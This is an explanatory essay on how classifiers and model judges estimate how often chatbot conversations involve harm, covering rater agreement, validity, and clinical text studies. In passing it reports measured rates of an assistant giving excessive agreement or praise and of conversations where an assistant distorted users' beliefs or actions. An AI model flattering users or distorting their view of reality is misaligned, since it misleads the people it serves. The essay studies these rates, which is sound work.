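Experts disagree on such questions too. When psychiatrists and psychologists reviewed ChatGPT's responses to difficult mental health conversations for OpenAI, they agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was desirable, which OpenAI calls fair agreement. Some of that agreement would occur by chance. If each clinician considered half of the responses desirable, two clinicians would agree on 50% by chance, and if each considered 80% desirable, they would agree on 68%.

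If each response had one correct rating and the clinicians made independent mistakes at equal rates, agreement of 71% to 77% would mean that each clinician was wrong about 13% to 18% of the time. This calculation doesn't apply directly to OpenAI's prevalence figures, because the clinicians judged ChatGPT's behaviour rather than the user's condition, and OpenAI had chosen hard cases. Most real conversations are about homework or code and would cause no disagreement. But OpenAI has published no agreement figure for labels on the user's condition.

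For a rare harm, human-level accuracy may not be good enough. If 0.1% of conversations were harmful, a clinician who wrongly labelled 1% of the harmless ones as harmful would find about ten false cases for every true one. A classifier that matched this clinician perfectly would make the same errors across millions of conversations.

Random mistakes by human raters lower their agreement with the classifier, because the classifier won't make the same mistakes. But mistakes that the raters and the classifier share raise agreement. If both treat dark jokes about dying as suicidal intent, for example, agreement is high even though the estimated prevalence of suicidal intent is wrong.

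This also makes it hard to interpret studies in which a model agrees with people better than they agree with each other. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (2026), Mengesha, Owen and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku decide whether records in a public database of AI incidents matched a given type of harm. They measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. For injuries involving autonomous vehicles, the average kappa was 0.69 between the model and a person and 0.56 between two people. For a question about chatbots, the values were 0.81 and 0.68.

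A model can agree with human raters more than they agree with each other because it makes fewer mistakes. Two people can disagree when either makes a mistake, while a model that makes none disagrees with a person only when that person makes one. But a model that shares the raters' misconceptions will also agree with them more. Mengesha and colleagues describe their comparison as a sanity check, since it rests on only three to six pairs of human raters per topic. One model-human pair agreed perfectly on the chatbot question, and they suspect that the rater may have seen the model's answers.

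In the autonomous vehicle task, the combined score also obscured the model's weaker agreement with people on whether the right kind of harmful event had occurred. On that judgment alone, the model's kappa with people was 0.51, compared with 0.80 between people.

High agreement on the labels did not guarantee a sensible count, either. The same system estimated how many cases of harm each record represented. For chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it, the estimated total rose from 2 in 2024 to between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Almost the entire increase came from two records that did not describe individual incidents, one of which was about OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of suicidal thoughts. The kappa of 0.81 did not reveal this problem, which Mengesha and colleagues found by reading the 12 matching records for 2025.

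### Whether models can replace human annotators

The case for using models to label text is stronger than these problems suggest. In 2023, Gilardi, Alizadeh and Kubli reported that ChatGPT outperformed crowd workers (people hired online for small tasks) at labelling text. Models are also cheap, don't tire and rarely stop following the guidelines partway through. If the realistic alternative is a hurried crowd worker, a model may well be the better annotator. Since 2023, researchers have concentrated on finding out when models are better.

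Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, proposed a formal test in which at least three people label the same 50 to 100 examples. The test leaves out each person in turn and compares both that person's labels and the model's with the remaining people's labels. The model wins a comparison if it matches the remaining people about as well as the left-out person does, with some allowance for the higher cost of human work. It passes the test if it wins against at least half of the people. Sharma and colleagues could not have run this test because they had only one labeller.

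Results on ten datasets varied widely by task. The most relevant dataset contains ratings, on ten aspects, of the emotional support that language models gave to queer teenagers. All six models passed on sensitivity, only one or two passed on each of five other aspects, and none passed on the remaining four. The models tended to fail on aspects that required emotional intelligence or understanding context. They were similarly uneven on photographs of skin lesions, where they could judge colour but had difficulty with shape.

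These models are now old, but *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) reached a similar conclusion after testing 18 models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro and versions of GPT-5.6, on 20 datasets. For each item, the researchers took three people's labels, replaced one with the model's label, and checked whether agreement within the group fell by more than a small margin. The models passed in 71 of 201 combinations of model and dataset (35%), or in 95 (47%) when each could use its best prompting method. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, passing on 16 of the 20 datasets.

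None of the models passed the test on a dataset about loneliness. The three human raters agreed almost perfectly, with a score of 0.90 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Replacing one of them with a model lowered the score to 0.61 at best. The question was clear enough for people to answer consistently, so the models failed because they did not detect something in the material that the people did.

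Whether a model passes also depends on who the annotators are. On a dataset about the safety of AI conversations, four models passed when Omar and colleagues pooled all the annotators. When they repeated the test within 13 demographic groups, three of the four failed among Latinx annotators. A company that validates its classifier against a few of its own staff can't tell whether other people would judge the same conversations harmful.

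Some evidence suggests that models that pass the test are accurate. One collection of images had known correct labels, so Omar and colleagues could compare test results with accuracy. Of the nine combinations of model and prompt that were at least as accurate as people, eight passed, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. But Omar and colleagues caution that the test can't detect errors that a model shares with the human annotators. They also found that a model answering at random can pass when people barely agree with each other.

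A model passes the test if it could replace one of several human annotators on about 100 typical items. That is also too few items to show that its false positive rate is below one in a thousand, which would take thousands of harmless items. A company could therefore have good grounds for replacing its annotators with a model and still publish a prevalence figure for a rare harm that is several times too high.

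Models may also make systematic errors that their instructions don't prevent. *HarmMetric Eval* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) tested model judges on answers to harmful requests. The judges overrated the harm of answers that agreed to help but contained nothing useful, even when instructed to treat such answers as harmless. Because the requests were deliberately harmful, the test doesn't show how often judges make this mistake in ordinary conversations. If they do make it there, every such error would push the measured rate of harm up.

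### How labelling choices change conclusions

Baumann and colleagues repeated 37 labelling tasks from 21 published social science datasets with 18 models and several prompts. They used the models' labels to test 2,361 hypotheses about differences between groups, such as whether one party's manifestos are further to the right on the economy than another's. They then compared each conclusion with the one that the human labels supported.

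"LLM hacking" is when the choice of model, prompt or settings leads a researcher to a wrong conclusion, whether intentionally or not. Even the best models led to wrong conclusions about 31% of the time, and the smallest about 50%. These percentages give equal weight to finding differences that don't exist and to missing or reversing real ones. GPT-4o performed best, so current models may do better.

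On several tasks, models scored above 0.93 on F1, a measure that combines precision and recall, and still led to wrong conclusions more than half the time. Agreement between the human annotators also did not predict which tasks would lead to wrong conclusions. A few errors can create or hide a difference if they are more common in one group than in the other.

Researchers' choice of model and prompt can also change the result. For 94% of the hypotheses where the human labels showed no significant difference, at least one combination of model and prompt produced a significant difference. For 68% of those with a real difference, at least one combination produced a significant difference in the opposite direction. A company that tries several prompts and publishes the result of one could get a misleading result in the same way, even if it chooses in good faith.

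Large differences were much more reliable than small ones. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe disempowerment potential in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in less than 1% of those about software development. A reasonable change of prompt would probably not reverse a gap that large. The gap between severe distortion of beliefs (1 in 1,300) and of value judgements (1 in 2,100) is much smaller and comes from two different prompts, so it could easily be a result of the prompts' wording.

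Baumann and colleagues also compared ways of preventing wrong conclusions. With only 100 human labels and no model labels, researchers found a difference that did not exist about 10% of the time. When they added a large number of uncorrected model labels, the rate rose to between 30% and 40%. Statistical corrections brought it back down but caused researchers to miss many more real differences.

For a harm as rare as severe reality distortion, human labels on 100 random conversations would not be enough. At a rate of 0.076%, a sample of that size has only a 7% chance of containing a severe case. People would have to label many thousands of random conversations, or use the classifier to choose which ones to read and then correct for that selection.

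## The difference between what a transcript shows and harm to a person

A classifier can label every conversation correctly and still produce the wrong figure for harm. In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) used a classifier that checks whether a user's messages contain affectionate or appreciative language towards the chatbot, such as "Thank you for being here". They used it only to describe conversations, but suppose a company with 10,000 users treated it as a measure of emotional dependence. Suppose also that 100 of those users are dependent and 60 of the 100 write affectionate messages, as do 1,440 of the other 9,900, most of them out of politeness. A perfect classifier would flag 1,500 users, or 15%, although only 1% are dependent. It would also miss the 40 dependent users who never write anything affectionate.

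In this example, the company wants to measure emotional dependence, which is the construct, and uses affectionate language as the label for it. The gap between the two is construct mismatch. A labelling error is a label applied contrary to its definition. People can find such errors by rereading the conversations, but here they would find none. The correction for false positives and missed cases wouldn't help either, because the classifier has a recall of 100% and a false positive rate of zero when measured against the label's definition.

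The same labels have a recall of 60% and a false positive rate of about 14.5% when measured against dependence. Correcting with those numbers does give the true figure of 1%. But to get those numbers, the company has to find out which users are dependent by some means other than the label.

*Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2019) discusses a case from US healthcare. Hospitals and insurers used software to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex health problems. The software was meant to find patients with the greatest need for care, but it predicted the cost of their care instead. Costs are easy to record accurately, but they also depend on access to care, and Black patients had much lower past costs than white patients with comparable needs. In one system that researchers analysed, only 18% of the selected patients were Black, and more accurate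 cost predictions would not have solved this.

### Two kinds of validity

Social scientists have long measured things they can't observe directly, such as ideology or social status. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025) argue in *Position* that people who evaluate AI systems should borrow social scientists' methods. They separate four levels. For emotional dependence, the first is the broad idea, which people understand differently. The second is an explicit definition that connects the idea to things one can observe. The third is the instrument, which for a classifier includes the prompt, the model and the rule for turning labels into a rate. The fourth is the resulting figure.

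Wallach and colleagues use these levels to separate the debate about whether the definition captures what people care about from the debate about whether the instrument follows the definition. False positive rates and agreement with human raters mostly concern the instrument. If a company publishes only a percentage and a short name for the harm, outsiders can't see what it decided to include in the definition, which makes the definition very hard to debate.

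Content validity is the extent to which the definition covers the harm and nothing else. OpenAI's figure for users who show suicidal planning or intent counts only explicit indicators, so the definition excludes a user who only hints at suicide, however well the classifier applies it. A definition can also be too broad. Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, interviewed 12 people who test language-model systems for demeaning or stereotyped treatment of social groups. One had rejected a public dataset meant for measuring gender bias because many of its examples just contained words about gender.

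Criterion validity is the extent to which the label tracks outside evidence, called the criterion. For emotional dependence, the criterion could be a questionnaire or an interview. *Development and Validation of a Scale for Measuring Instructors' Attitudes* (2010), a paper on statistics teachers, follows the usual distinction between concurrent and predictive validity. Researchers collect the criterion at the same time as the measure to test concurrent validity, and later to test predictive validity. A classifier that flags users who later report losing touch with friends would have predictive validity.

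The criterion used to check a label must not share the label's weaknesses. Jacobs and Wallach give the example of COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to score a defendant's risk of reoffending. Its developers defined reoffending as a new arrest. COMPAS scores would probably correlate with those of other tools based on arrests, but the correlation would not reveal that some arrests are mistaken and many crimes never lead to an arrest. Human labels for conversations have a similar weakness. A person who reads the transcript can check whether the classifier followed the definition, but usually knows no more than the classifier about what happened to the user afterwards.

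Both kinds of validity are matters of degree and depend on the setting. Wallach and colleagues recommend checking them again whenever someone uses an instrument in a new context. A definition of dependence that works for an app sold as a companion may work badly for a general assistant, because people who consult the assistant fifty times a day may be programmers at work.

### Different definitions of the same harm

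Classifiers can differ widely on hate speech when nobody fixes its definition. Fasching and Lelkes (2025), in *Model-Dependent Moderation*, compared seven systems: moderation tools from OpenAI, Google and Mistral, and four general language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. They built more than 1.3 million sentences from templates by combining the names of 125 groups of people with hateful, neutral or positive phrases, and had each system score the same sentences from 0 to 1. Average scores for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.51 for Google's Perspective API to 0.94 for Mistral's moderation tool.

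Part of that range may come from the scales. Some systems' scores measure confidence that a sentence breaks a rule, while others measure how hateful it is, so 0.5 may not mean the same in both. But a difference in scales can't easily explain the results on positive sentences. Mistral's tool scored praise for members of the Ku Klux Klan above 0.99, and OpenAI's scored it at 0.03. Judging from their outputs, Mistral's tool flags anything above about 0.63 and OpenAI's above about 0.40, so only Mistral's would flag this praise. When a sentence combined praise with a slur for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's tool gave 0.02 to 0.14.

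Neither answer is clearly an error, because some people think a slur is hateful whatever the rest of the sentence says, and others judge the sentence as a whole. The systems seem to have applied different concepts under the same name. *xList-Hate* (2026) similarly concludes from earlier studies that language models used for moderation do not share a single, stable notion of hate speech.

Fasching and Lelkes gave the language models no definition, to see which one each model would apply by itself. A detailed definition would probably have reduced the disagreement. Their sentences were also artificial, and the models date from 2024. The result is still relevant to harm figures because some of the prompts used to produce them are nearly as open. Clio's question about how "concerning" a conversation is leaves most of the definition to the model. If a company then changes the model, it may change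 what the figures measure, even if the prompt stays the same.

Comparisons between companies have the same problem. If one company finds twice as much emotional reliance as another, its users may be more reliant, or its definition may be broader. Sharma and colleagues published the prompts for their disempowerment study partly so others could apply the same definitions to other assistants.

### Four things a classifier can count

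People often use "harm" for any of four things a classifier might count. These can occur separately, and the published figures include measures of all four.

| What the classifier counts | Published examples | What the count leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Signs of distress that the user brought | OpenAI's 0.15% of users for suicidal planning and 0.07% for psychosis or mania; severe vulnerability in about 1 in 300 Claude conversations | Whether the assistant made things better or worse |
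| Replies that break company policy | OpenAI's rates of disallowed content; excessive agreement or praise in 9% of Claude's guidance conversations | Whether the reply affected the user |
| Potential for harm | Severe reality distortion potential in about 1 in 1,300 Claude conversations | Whether the harm followed |
| Harm that occurred | Signs that a user adopted and acted on a false belief, in 0.048% of Claude conversations | Harm that the user did not mention |

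OpenAI also estimated heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which is harder to classify. Like suicidal intent, it shows in the user's messages, but unlike suicidal intent, it can only develop through using ChatGPT. Whether it is a harm depends on the rest of the person's life.

Construct mismatch is smallest for replies that break a policy, because whoever checks the label can read both the reply and the rule. These replies are also what a company can change most directly. A count of flattering replies is a good measure of whether a new model flatters users less than the old one, and it requires no information about how the users are doing. The mismatch arises when someone presents the count as a number of people harmed. A policy can also forbid replies that hurt nobody or permit replies that hurt someone.

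Signs of distress are the weakest evidence that the product caused harm. Many people have suicidal thoughts for reasons unrelated to AI, and some of them use ChatGPT. With hundreds of millions of users, OpenAI would find many such conversations even if its assistant always responded perfectly. The number of these conversations is useful for deciding how much to invest in crisis support. To estimate the assistant's effect, researchers would have to compare these users with similar people who did not use it, or used it differently.

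When people cite a figure, they can put it in the wrong row of the table. For example, Mengesha and colleagues' system counted OpenAI's estimate of users with suicidal thoughts towards its total for chatbots that encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. The estimate measured only what users had written, not how ChatGPT had answered.

### Potential and actual disempowerment

Sharma and colleagues are unusually careful to distinguish what a transcript shows from harm to a person. Whether a conversation has disempowered someone depends on the facts and on that person's own values, and a transcript seldom contains enough to establish either. If a user asks Claude to write a message ending a relationship and then sends it, the message may say exactly what the user wanted to say, or the user may regret it for years.

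They therefore mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They use the analogy of a doctor, who controls a patient's access to medicines and much of what the patient understands about the illness. The doctor therefore has the potential to disempower the patient, but whether this happens depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers the patient's own interest. By this standard, there can be a lot of potential for disempowerment with very little harm.

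In conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment, Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that disempowerment had happened, which they call actualised disempowerment. The signs included users expressing regret or acting on a false belief. They found actualised distortion of beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and actualised distortion of actions in 0.018%. They found no actualised distortion of value judgements, but warn that this doesn't mean there was none.

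About 7,200 of the 1.5 million conversations had moderate or severe potential for reality distortion. Roughly one in ten of those, or about 720 (0.048% of all conversations), also contained signs that this potential had been realised. In the rest, the user may have ignored Claude, or may have believed it and closed the window, and the data would look the same in either case.

Harm can also continue without the user noticing. Most of the users with signs of actualised reality distortion still held the belief and expressed no regret. Others may regret following Claude's advice but never return to say so. Those who do return may start a new conversation, and Sharma and colleagues analysed each conversation separately.

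If there are no false flags, the true rate is the measured rate divided by the share of harmed users who leave a sign in the same conversation. A measured rate of 0.048% would mean a true rate of about 0.1% if half of them leave a sign, or about 1% if one in twenty does. Researchers can't estimate this share from the conversations alone, because the conversations don't show how many harmed users left no sign. The share may also change over time. For example, a product change that drove harmed users away sooner would lower the measured rate without preventing any harm.

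User ratings don't reliably show harm either. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential had a higher share of positive ratings than average. So did conversations with signs of actualised reality distortion, as would be expected if users didn't realise that their new beliefs were false. Conversations with actualised distortion of actions had a lower share of positive ratings than average, but the classifier often identified these from users' expressions of regret, so unhappy users were probably overrepresented.

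Even calling a response a "distortion" can assume facts that aren't in the transcript. Among conversations with moderate or severe potential for reality distortion, the most common subject was what other people think or feel. If Claude tells a user that their partner is manipulative, the only evidence available to the classifier is the user's account of the partner. Claude's claim could seriously distort the user's view of the partner, or it could be correct and help the user leave an abusive relationship.

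### Cases that text alone cannot settle

Fiction and role-play are the most familiar difficulty. Phang and colleagues told their classifiers to ignore the content of a story when a user asks for help writing one. This rule correctly excludes a novelist who asks how a character might plan a suicide, but it also excludes a user who describes their own plans as a character's. Without the rule, the classifier would count the novelist too. A company can choose which group to misclassify, but the better choice depends on how common each group is, which is generally unknown.

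Role-play can also be part of the harm. Sharma and colleagues found users who called Claude "Master" and asked its permission to do things. The same group of conversations also included creative role-play and code with comments such as "Problem solved, my master". Among users with a romantic attachment to an AI, over half explicitly described the relationship as real. It is unclear whether the rest were role-playing, but months of role-play may affect a person anyway.

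In the same analysis, the classifier flagged many users who had Claude call *them* "Master". This was a labelling error, since the definition covered only users who treated the AI as an authority. A better prompt could correct it, but the classifier would still be unable to tell from the text alone whether a user means what they write.

Hidden intent is even harder to detect. Suppose a carer and someone planning an overdose send an identically worded question about the maximum dose of a medicine. Any classifier or human reader that sees only this text has to give both the same label. If one in 500 people who send the question is at risk, flagging all of them gives a precision of 0.2%, and flagging none gives a recall of zero. Earlier conversations might help distinguish the two people, but a classifier that reads one conversation at a time can't use them.

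Sharma and colleagues screened out users who revealed harmful intentions, on the grounds that an assistant should not empower someone to do harm. That suits a study of disempowerment, but it means that the rates do not cover harm to third parties, such as a person the user is stalking.

Some harms do not exist in any single conversation. A student might spend four hours an evening talking to an assistant about films and stop seeing friends, and a classifier could correctly label each chat harmless. Phang and colleagues acknowledge that harm from repeated use may not occur within one conversation and may not be visible in the user's exchanges with the model. A company can add up one user's chats to identify heavy use, but it can't tell from the total whether the user has stopped seeing friends or had none to begin with.

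Treating a count of distressed users as a measure of harm can also overstate the harm, because the assistant may have helped some of them. If someone writes that they want to die, the assistant responds well, and the person calls a friend, OpenAI's measure would still correctly count them among users with signs of suicidal intent. The figure would rise if ChatGPT became better at helping and more people in crisis turned to it, and would fall if ChatGPT treated such people so coldly that they stopped mentioning their problems.

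### The OpenAI and MIT study

Phang and colleagues, in a collaboration between OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, ran the best public test of such classifiers against outside evidence. They studied affective use of ChatGPT, meaning use with an emotional purpose, such as seeking comfort. They combined automated analysis of ordinary use with a survey and a randomised trial.

Phang and colleagues wrote 25 classifiers. Five broad ones check a whole conversation for loneliness, vulnerability, problematic use, low self-esteem and possible dependence on the model. If one of these returns "yes", the software runs the related classifiers from a set of 20 narrower ones. Twelve of the 20 concern the user's messages, six the assistant's and two an exchange between them. They cover cues such as the user seeking support or preferring the chatbot to people, or the assistant using a pet name like "honey". The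 researchers tested each classifier on a small set of internal examples and expected some mistakes.

They then ran about 36 million classifications on more than 3 million ChatGPT Advanced Voice Mode conversations, without anyone reading or listening to them. They compared a random group of voice users with a group of heavy users, who had been among the 1,000 most active voice users on at least one day. Most cues were rare. Among about 6,000 heavy users who mostly spoke English, the majority triggered most classifiers in few or none of their conversations, while a small number triggered them in more than half. An average across all users would hide this small group.

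ChatGPT also showed a short survey to people in both groups, and 4,076 responded. For about 400 of them, Phang and colleagues could compare the answers with the classifiers' results. The table gives the share of conversations with each cue, grouped by users' responses to the statement "I consider ChatGPT to be a friend".

| Cue | Strongly disagree | Disagree | Neither | Agree | Strongly agree |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
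| Assistant uses a pet name | 0.8% | 2.7% | 2.7% | 4.2% | 11.2% |
| User seeks support | 10.8% | 11.5% | 16.6% | 22.0% | 21.4% |
| User is affectionate or appreciative | 15.0% | 17.2% | 20.3% | 24.6% | 26.6% |
| Assistant asks personal questions | 26.6% | 29.5% | 37.2% | 44.2% | 45.3% |

The classifiers had no access to the survey, yet they flagged cues more often among users who said they regarded ChatGPT as a friend. This is evidence of concurrent validity, because such a consistent pattern across different cues would be unlikely if the labels were mostly noise. The result supports using the classifiers to compare groups of users, which is how Phang and colleagues mainly used them.

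The survey does not establish how high any of these rates is. If the pet-name classifier found only half of all pet names in every group, the true rates would be twice as high but the pattern would be the same. The survey also can't show which cues indicate a problem. Even users who strongly disagreed that ChatGPT was a friend were affectionate or appreciative in 15% of their conversations, so this cue is a poor way to identify people with an emotional bond.

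Friendship is also different from harm. Someone who considers ChatGPT a friend may be isolated because of it, less lonely because of it, or unaffected. It is also unclear whether pet names make users feel closer to ChatGPT or users who already feel close ask for them. The 400 people may not represent voice users in general, because they chose to answer a pop-up on the website, and Advanced Voice Mode was at first available only on mobile devices.

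#### The 28-day trial

In the trial, the researchers recruited 2,539 people, of whom 981 completed the study. They asked participants to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to use text, a neutral voice or an engaging voice, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or topics of their choice. They used questionnaires to measure loneliness, contact with family and friends, emotional dependence on ChatGPT and problematic use of it.

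At the end of the trial, participants were on average slightly less lonely but also socialised less. Those who used ChatGPT more were lonelier and socialised less than those who used it little. This doesn't show that heavy use caused the difference, because participants chose how much to use it beyond the minimum, and people who socialised little at the start tended to use it more. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show how participants would have fared without ChatGPT.

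Phang and colleagues also ran the classifiers on the trial's 31,857 conversations, so the classifiers' results can be compared with the questionnaires. Some comparisons support the classifiers. Participants who were lonelier at the start showed more emotional cues, and those who used ChatGPT most had more cues and higher emotional dependence at the end. A classifier is more likely to flag a cue by mistake in a long conversation. Adjusting for this lowered the heaviest users' scores somewhat, but the pattern remained.

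Early scores for emotional dependence and problematic use, which the researchers first measured after a week, showed no similar relation to the cues. A company would most want a classifier to detect these two problems, and the broad classifiers had included questions about both.

The random assignment provides an even better test because it changed the number of emotional cues, which was highest among participants assigned personal topics. After accounting for time spent, they ended up lonelier than participants who chose their own topics, but they were less emotionally dependent and showed less problematic use. These differences faded among people who used ChatGPT for longer. A company that used the cues to measure dependence would have concluded that personal topics increased it.

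OpenAI's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) reports a similar result for the engaging voice, which produced more emotional cues in the assistant's messages than the neutral voice but did not lead to worse outcomes for users. In ordinary use, voice conversations had triggered most of the classifiers 3 to 10 times as often as text conversations. But when the researchers assigned people to voice in the trial, they found no clear increase, so people who want emotional conversations probably choose voice more often.

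The classifiers may still be useful for studying harm despite these results. Because the trial assigned people personal topics, cues in those conversations may mean less than cues that arise spontaneously. Four weeks may be too short for dependence to develop, and the outcomes are self-reported. More than 60% of the people recruited did not complete the trial, and if people badly affected by ChatGPT were more likely to drop out, the questionnaires would understate the harm too.

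## Evidence from clinical text on inferring a person's condition

For more than a decade, psychiatrists and computer scientists have tried to infer people's mental states from social media posts, hospital notes and text messages. Using a classifier to label a ChatGPT user as suicidal is the same kind of inference. But clinical researchers sometimes have a diagnosis or questionnaire result for the person, which AI companies rarely have for their users. Clinical text is therefore useful for estimating how large construct mismatch can be.

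Researchers in this field may check a classifier's accuracy in any of three ways. They can compare its output with the judgment of clinicians or trained staff who read the same text, with a structured interview or standard questionnaire given to the writer, or with what later happens to the writer, such as a suicide attempt. Only interviews, questionnaires and later events can reveal what the text leaves out.

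### Models trained on public signs of schizophrenia

*Methodological Gaps in Predicting Mental Health States from Social Media* (Ernala, Birnbaum and colleagues, 2019) tested the same models against two of these standards. Few researchers had access to patients at the time, so most trained their models on proxies, meaning online behaviour that might indicate a diagnosis. Ernala and colleagues recreated three such proxies for schizophrenia from Twitter data. The first was following a support organisation for people with schizophrenia and their carers (861 users). The second was posting about one's own diagnosis (412 users). The third was posting about one's own diagnosis in a way that psychiatrists judged genuine. Two psychiatrists read such posts from 635 users, along with the ten posts before and after each one, and picked out 153 users whose claims seemed genuine. The psychiatrists agreed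 well, with a kappa of 0.81.

For each proxy, the researchers trained a simple statistical model to tell these users from similar ones who had never mentioned schizophrenia. The models relied on how often people used particular words and types of words. The researchers trained a fourth model on the Facebook and Twitter archives of people with a clinical diagnosis of schizophrenia and of healthy volunteers. They tested all four models on 20 patients and 9 volunteers whose data they had kept out of training.

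They scored the models by AUC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

| Training data | AUC on data of the same kind | AUC on the 29 people | Patients flagged, of 20 | Healthy people flagged, of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followers of the support organisation | 0.95 | 0.20 | 2 | 5 |
| Users who reported a diagnosis | 0.80 | 0.38 | 12 | 7 |
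| Reports that psychiatrists judged genuine | 0.85 | 0.51 | 15 | 8 |
| Diagnosed patients | 0.76 | 0.82 | 14 | 1 |

The model that scored best on the kind of data it was trained on did worst on the patients. The model trained on the psychiatrists' selection flagged 23 of the 29 people and classified 16 correctly (55%). Labeling everyone a patient would have classified 20 correctly (69%).

The proxy models learned to recognise people who talk about mental illness. The model trained on followers treated "mental health", "illness" and "help" as strong signs of schizophrenia, and swearing as a sign of its absence. It flagged a healthy volunteer who had written about using a phone in day mode "because I am mentally ill". The model trained on the psychiatrists' selection missed a patient who posted mostly about travel and hobbies. The patients in the study seldom discussed their illness or asked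 for support online, and most had private accounts.

The test included only nine healthy people, so each one changes the false positive rate by 11 percentage points. A bigger problem is that all the proxy data came from Twitter, while 99% of the posts from patients and volunteers came from Facebook, so the proxy models were tested on a new platform as well as new people. Ernala and colleagues argued that the language on the two platforms was equivalent, because its similarity was 0.98 for patients and 0.84 for volunteers, where 1 means identical. But they took a similarity of 0.91 between the followers' language and the patients' as evidence of a difference. They calculated the two measures somewhat differently, but the platform could still explain much of the fall.

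Harrigian, Aguirre and Dredze made this explanation more plausible in *Do Models of Mental Health Based on Social Media Data Generalize?* (2020). They trained depression classifiers on data from one social media platform and found that the classifiers performed substantially worse on data from another.

The psychiatrists may also have been right about the 153 users. People who announce a diagnosis on Twitter can have schizophrenia and still write very differently from most patients. A company that tuned its classifier on users who openly tell the assistant they are in crisis would have a similar problem.

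### What language models have changed

Researchers would no longer build a classifier from word counts, but they still use proxies. *Predicting Mental Health Help-Seeking Behaviour on Reddit* (2026) lists proxy labels and missing control groups among the field's common limitations. A language model doesn't need training on proxies, because a researcher can describe the condition in a prompt. A current model can also use context, so it would probably not mistake a joke about phone settings for schizophrenia. But it still can't detect an illness that the person never writes about.

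*Large Language Models and Text Embeddings for Detecting Depression and Suicide* (Lho, Park and colleagues, 2025) tested general-purpose models on text from psychiatric patients in Seoul, who had finished incomplete sentences about themselves and other people. Korean psychiatrists often use this test. The researchers compared the models' answers with the patients' results on standard questionnaires. On these questionnaires, 810 of 1,064 patients (76%) scored as having clinically significant depression, and 412 of 882 (47%) as having a high risk of suicide.

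GPT-4o was 81% accurate at classifying depression from the patients' sentences about themselves. Answering "depressed" every time would have been 76% accurate. The model gave only yes-or-no answers, so its recall and false positive rate can be calculated from the published accuracy and AUC. They were about 90% and 46% for depression, and about 69% and 22% for suicide risk.

Changing the prompt had a large effect on the measured rate. When Lho and colleagues added four labelled examples to the depression prompt, the share of patients that GPT-4o flagged fell from about 80% to about 62%, which is further from the questionnaires' 76%. Recall fell to about 74% and the false positive rate to about 23%, while the AUC improved from 0.72 to 0.75. A company that chose its prompt by AUC would therefore have got the worse prevalence estimate.

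These false positive rates would be far lower in ordinary ChatGPT traffic, because even the patients without depression were psychiatric patients writing about themselves in a test designed to bring out difficult feelings. Some of GPT-4o's errors may also be disagreements about borderline cases, because the questionnaires apply a sharp cut-off to a condition that varies by degree. For example, patients counted as high risk if they scored 15 or more on the scale for suicidal thoughts, although that scale has no validated cut-off.

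### Private messages from adolescents

*Identifying suicide-related language in smartphone keyboard entries among high-risk adolescents* (Bloom, Treves and colleagues, 2026) uses text from a setting closer to ordinary use of an assistant. Adolescents, most at elevated risk of suicide, agreed to let an app record what they typed on their phones, including messages and web searches. Trained staff labelled 171,468 entries from 22 of them and found that 749 (0.44%) were about suicide.

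GPT-4o mini found 86% of the 749, but only 36% of its flags were correct. That implies a false positive rate of about 0.7% and a measured rate of about 1.0%, more than twice the true rate. A list of suicide-related words and phrases, adapted by the researchers to teenagers' slang, also found 86%, and 57% of its flags were correct. GPT-4o mini was a small model even in 2024, and the researchers gave it no special training, so a stronger model might well do better than the list.

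Bloom and colleagues then ran the word list on all the entries from one group of 140 adolescents. Staff read the 8,247 entries it flagged and judged 4,399 to be about suicide. The researchers estimated that only 14.5% of these expressed the writer's current and serious intention or wish to end their life. Another 20.2% were jokes or exaggeration, such as "kms" (short for "kill myself") after missing a bus. When the researchers asked GPT-4o mini to pick out serious, current statements by writers about themselves, it found 65% of them, and 34% of its picks were right.

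The study also recorded which of the 140 adolescents had a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour, so the researchers could compare each kind of language with information from outside the text. They used odds ratios, where 1 means the language was equally common in those with and without such a history.

| Entries counted | Odds ratio for adolescents with a history |
|---|---|
| Flagged by the word list | 1.33 |
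| Flagged by the word list, then by GPT-4o mini as serious, current and about the writer | 2.70 |
| About suicide, according to staff | 1.93 |
| Serious, current and about the writer, according to staff | 3.27 |
| Jokes or exaggeration, according to staff | 0.98 |

A classifier that flagged the jokes about suicide would agree with a human reader looking for suicide-related text, but the jokes showed no relation to the writer's history. GPT-4o mini, by contrast, agreed poorly with staff about which statements were serious, but its labels still doubled the word list's odds ratio. So a classifier that makes many errors can be useful for comparing groups, even if the rate it measures is far off.

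Only 31 of the 99 adolescents with a history of suicidal thoughts or behaviour ever typed anything about their own suicidal behaviour, compared with 1 of the 41 without one. Even a classifier that matched the staff perfectly on this label would have missed the other 68. This is partly because the history includes people who had suicidal thoughts but never acted on them. It also covers a whole lifetime, and someone who was suicidal at 13 may have no reason to mention it at 17.

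### Agreement with readers and with other evidence

Setting the studies side by side shows how much the reference standard matters, although the people, texts and models differ too.

| Study | What the classifier read | Reference standard | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stamatis and colleagues | 600 conversations with the chatbot Ash | Clinicians who read the same conversations | 100% (6 of 6) | 0.8% |
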